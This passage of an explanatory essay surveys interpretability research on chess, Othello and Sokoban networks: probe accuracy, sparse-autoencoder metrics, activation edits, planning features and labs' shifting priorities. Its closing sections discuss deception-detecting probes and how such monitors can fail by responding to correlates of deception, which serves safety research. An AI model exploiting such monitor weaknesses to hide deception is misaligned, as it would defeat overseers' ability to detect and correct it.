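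Their first metric, coverage, measures how well the best single feature matches each property:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

coverage = average over properties of the highest F1 that any feature reaches

Suppose 100 boards have a White knight on f3. If a feature is active on 60 of them and on 20 other boards, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67.

The second metric, board reconstruction, measures how well the features together recover the board. Using 1,000 games, the researchers find every feature that, when active, correctly indicates some property of the board at least 95% of the time. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a property holds whenever one of its features is active, and score the resulting board by F1. A feature for "pawn on e4 and knight on f3" scores badly on coverage, because it misses every knight on f3 when there is no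 pawn on e4, but it helps to reconstruct the board.

| Property | Linear probe | Best coverage | Best reconstruction | Best coverage, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces on squares | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Absolute pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

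The last column comes from autoencoders trained on a copy of the network with random weights. (For pieces on squares, another table in the paper gives a coverage of 0.41 and a reconstruction score of 0.67, without explaining the difference.)

The random copy is essential for reading these numbers. A feature that is active on every board has perfect recall, and its precision is simply the share p of boards with the property, so

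F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

If the player can give check on 35% of boards, this useless feature scores 0.52. The trained network's 0.54 is therefore barely an improvement, and its 0.33 for pins is only a little better than the random copy's 0.25. Its 0.38 for forks is a much larger gain, though the score is similarly low. The perfect score for being in check may be less impressive than it seems, because the game text marks checks with a plus sign.

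The linear probe helps show whether a low score is due to the autoencoder or the network. A probe trained specifically on forks scores only 0.68, so the network may not represent forks in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Karvonen and colleagues draw this conclusion for six of their 15 categories of property and leave open whether the network represents them in some other form. For pieces on squares, the probe scores 0.98 and the autoencoders 0.85, which is a clearer failure of the autoencoders because the network does represent that information.

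Autoencoders with 8,192 features scored higher than those with 4,096 on the new metrics, coverage and reconstruction, but looked no better on the usual proxy metrics. Even with exact labels, though, shortcuts can raise scores. Reconstruction scored 0.01 after the network's first layer, where there is very little information about the board. It rose to 0.52 when the researchers also counted pieces still on their starting squares, because a character's position in the text shows roughly how far the game has gone.

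### A board worked out from text

The chess network in that study is Chess-GPT, from Karvonen's (2024) *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. It reads a game as text, one character at a time ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"), with no square tokens. It is trained only to predict the next character and is never given the board or the rules. Karvonen trained two versions on 16 million Lichess games, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million parameters. The larger one makes legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish's weakest setting, which plays at about 1300 Elo. By the tenth turn, none of the 100 games Karvonen sampled matched a game in the training data, so it wasn't reciting memorized games.

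To do this, the network has to keep track of the pieces. "Nf3" gives only the square where the knight lands, so the network must know where both knights stand to tell which one moved. Linear probes on the larger network correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for a network with random weights. That is an average of about 0.26 errors per board (64 × 0.004), so the probes must have got at least 74% of boards entirely right.

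These probes show that the network represents the board, but not how it computes that representation. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei proposes an algorithm for this computation in a similar network.

Chess-GPT also estimates how good the players are. A probe could tell games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on the random network. To find a direction for skill, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games of each kind and subtracted one average from the other. Adding this direction to Chess-GPT's activations raised its score against Stockfish only from 69.6% to 72.3% in normal games, but from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves.

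This seems to happen because the network imitates whoever appears to be playing. The skill probe classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as low-skill. Chess-GPT could apparently play them better but predicted weak moves, much as Maia-2 keeps its chess knowledge when it predicts the moves of low-rated players. The steering result is also more convincing than most, because a push in a meaningless direction can easily damage a network's play but is unlikely to improve it.

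### Editing the board inside the network

Karvonen next checked whether the network uses the board that the probes can read. For each position, Karvonen picked a piece the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the network's activations, leaving the input text unchanged. If the edit worked, the network should behave as if the piece were gone. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on the board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Choosing the best edit strength separately for each position raised it to about 98%, though that is an upper bound and not a fair test. The edits also blurred the network's representation of other pawns.

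Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, ran almost 500,000 edits and similar controls on the internal representations of a 12-layer chess language model. In one example, the game begins 1.e4 d5, and the network gives a 75.8% probability to capturing the pawn on d5. Davis and colleagues used probe directions to change the network's representation of the board, putting that pawn back on d7 and advancing another black pawn to e5, where it blocks White's pawn on e4. The network then switched to moving the pawn on d2, with a probability of 76%.

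On average, the edits raised the probability the network gave to moves that were legal on the altered board from 41.0% to 88.8%. Random vectors of the same length left the top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time. Random directions are a weak control, as the pin study showed, but here the output has to fit one particular altered board, and few wrong directions would achieve that. The measure does not cover the quality of the move. A network could play legally on the altered board and still evaluate it as if the piece were there. An engine could check for this.

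The best layers for reading the board again differed from the best layers for changing it. Probes were most accurate at layers 7 and 8, while edits worked best between layers 3 and 7. Davis and colleagues explain that early edits come before the network has worked out the board, and late edits come after it has used it. They expect the same pattern in other transformers, at different layers.

They also tried edits based on sparse autoencoders, which barely improved on making no edit at all. They blame the training, which rewards accurate reconstruction but not separating colour, piece and square. Sparsity may have contributed more than they allow, because only about 14 features were active at a time, too few to give each piece on a full board its own feature. Karvonen and colleagues had said that their metrics don't show whether features are useful for later tasks, and this result is evidence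 that features can score well on those metrics without being useful.

Chess also allows a test that is rarely possible with ordinary text, because different move orders can lead to the same position. Davis and colleagues found that such games produce much more similar activations than unrelated games do, especially in late layers. They take this as evidence that the network represents the board and not just the move history. However, two games that reach the same board usually contain many of the same moves. Comparing them with games that share as many moves but end in a different position would be a stricter test.

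### Labels written by people

Davis and colleagues point out that a probe can find only concepts that someone has defined in advance. They consider defining them easy in chess because the rules supply the concepts. That is true of a pawn on e5 or an absolute pin, but less true of a fork. Litman counts a royal fork only if the forking piece is safe from capture, while McGrath and colleagues also count forks that lose the forking piece.

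These studies use "fork" for different sets of positions, and the definition affects the results. In Maia-3, the excess shift towards later layers was more than twice as large for Litman's royal knight forks as for puzzles with Lichess's broader "fork" label.

Exact rules also don't guarantee that a network uses concepts people have named. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, measured this problem in Othello, a simpler game in which players place discs and flip the opposing discs they trap between their own. Zhang trained a small transformer on random games on a 6-by-6 board, so it had to learn only the rules, not strategy. Zhang then split its activations into sparse features and tried to predict when each would be active, using decision trees built from about 700 hand-written facts about the game.

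Trees predicted 58.1% of the transcoder features in the first layer almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99), but only 1.8% in the sixth and last layer. Across the network, even large collections of trees could not predict between 13% and 20% of features, and Zhang concludes that the list of facts was inadequate. The features themselves may be part of the problem. About 14 are active at a time in the first layer but 238 in the last, which is too many for a sparse description. In either case, chess networks that have learned strategy are likely to contain more features that no existing list covers.

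### Squares as addresses

Much of what researchers have learned about Leela and Maia-3 depends on the networks having one token per square. Jenner and colleagues knew where to look for a future rook move on h4 because the network has a vector for that square. Monroe and colleagues argue from this that a network's design should match its domain, since the design that made their networks stronger also made the networks' attention easier to read.

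A chess network that reads text looks quite different inside. In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar (2024) examined all 144 attention heads of the language model from *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. This model receives each move as two tokens, a starting square and a destination. When they averaged attention over the openings of 1,000 games, many heads showed stripes or checkerboards that match the repeating structure of the notation. The most common pattern, found in 20 heads, is attention to one player's past moves. Heads that follow knights or bishops may exist too, but averaging would hide them because the square at a given token position varies from game to game.

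Unlike a token that represents a chess square, a token in ordinary language has no fixed meaning. Everything that affects the next word has to reach the last token's vector, where it mixes with grammar, topic and style. A researcher who suspects that a language model is planning something therefore has no equivalent of a square such as h4 to examine. Repeating the look-ahead experiments on a text-based chess network would show how much of the method works without a token for each square, while keeping the rules of chess and the engine.

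### World models and heuristics in Othello

Researchers have already had a dispute about Othello networks much like the one over Leela's look-ahead. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on Othello moves and recovered the board from its activations with nonlinear probes. When they edited this internal board, the model chose moves that were legal on the edited board. Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes also work if the discs are labeled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Both results suggested that the network keeps an internal model of the game.

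A 2024 post on LessWrong argued that the same network had learned "a bag of heuristics", many small rules that each handle part of the board and together usually give the right answer. Zhang finds support for this view in the simple features of the early layers, some of which each represent a specific move. When Zhang swapped the feature for "the move is 32" with the one for "the move is 18", the probability of a move that is legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. All six of Zhang's interventions used a single game, so they show that such features can affect the network's predictions, but not how often they do.

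Both descriptions could be true. A collection of local rules could compute the board, and later layers could use the result. Probes and edits test for that result, so they can succeed whether local rules or a general procedure produced it. The difference should appear in situations the network was never trained on. Davis and colleagues' chess model made most of its illegal suggestions immediately after pawn promotions, which are rare in its training data. That fits a network that has learned the rules of chess unevenly, though a good general procedure with one badly learned part would fail in the same place.

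### Plans and overrides outside chess

The puzzle game Sokoban is a clearer example of planning. A player pushes boxes onto targets in a maze, and a careless push can make the level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error. Using linear probes, the researchers could predict from each square's activations which way the network would move or push a box there. When they added the vectors learned by the probes to the activations, the network took a different route.

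That experiment is missing from the work on Leela, where Jenner's team had no example of a probe direction making the network choose a different move. Sokoban is easier to study in two respects. It has no opponent, so a plan is a single path that doesn't have to account for replies. The Sokoban network is also recurrent, running the same layers several times before each move, while Leela makes one pass through 15 different layers. Researchers can watch a plan form over the repetitions, and extra repetitions help the Sokoban network solve more levels.

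Language models can also plan ahead, at least over short distances. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the model started the second line, features for words that could end it, such as "rabbit", were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended differently, and when they added a "green" feature, it ended in "green". Like Leela, the model represented a later step and used it to choose earlier ones. But the researchers could recognize the plan because few words fit the rhyme, and most plans that matter for safety don't have such a short list of possible endings.

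The forgotten puzzles also have a counterpart in language models. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models examples with wrong labels and then asked them to label a new case. Answers read from middle layers were often more accurate than the final ones, because attention heads in the late layers copied the wrong labels. With a logit lens, this looks much like Leela favoring a sacrifice at layer 12 but not at the output.

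The causes differ, though. The language model's late layers follow misleading examples in the prompt, and such a model is trained to continue patterns. Leela's input contains nothing misleading, and its training would have rewarded the move it discards. The method of reading every layer therefore carries over from chess, as does the warning that a wrong output doesn't mean the right answer was absent from earlier layers. Explaining why a network overrides that answer requires studying the network in question.

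In other networks, the late layers may just complete a choice of move that began in earlier layers. Davis and Sukthankar found that the early layers of their chess language model already favoured moves that the final layer ranked highly, but the top move usually emerged only in the last three of 12 layers.

### The case for and against complete explanations

Jenner considers the look-ahead results only mildly useful for AI safety, and the largest laboratories have been moving away from this kind of research. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully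 by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning and finding the causes of unwanted actions.

Chess networks seem remote from this work because they produce no written reasoning. A language model can write thousands of words before it answers, and it produces each word with another pass that can use all the text before it. A finding about what fits into one pass is therefore weak evidence about what a model can work out in writing.

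One of Lindsey's reasons for the shift makes the single pass more relevant again. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models do more of their reasoning internally, safety teams depend more on tools that read activations, and those tools can fail in the ways that research on chess networks has exposed. For instance, a linear probe used to monitor for deception might respond to something that accompanies deception, just as the pin direction may have responded to the alignment of king and rook rather than to the pin itself. Developers could check a method for such errors on chess networks before relying on it elsewhere, although a method that works in chess could still fail on concepts with no exact definition.

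*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal, arguing that understanding mechanisms makes it much easier to figure out what is going on. It cites progress towards simpler circuits that match the network's behaviour more rigorously. Chess is a discouraging example so far. The rules are exact and the networks are small, yet Litman had to rename the supposed fork detector after further tests, and Lin and colleagues could not find the main route by which a pawn on g2 affects a mate on h7.

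The smallest of the three main Maia-3 networks would still be a reasonable place to attempt a complete explanation. It has 64 attention heads, and Litman has already measured how each one affects knight forks. The explanation would also have to cover the feed-forward layers, and it should predict the logit of Ne7+ on boards not used to develop it, including those where a bishop on b4 can capture the knight.
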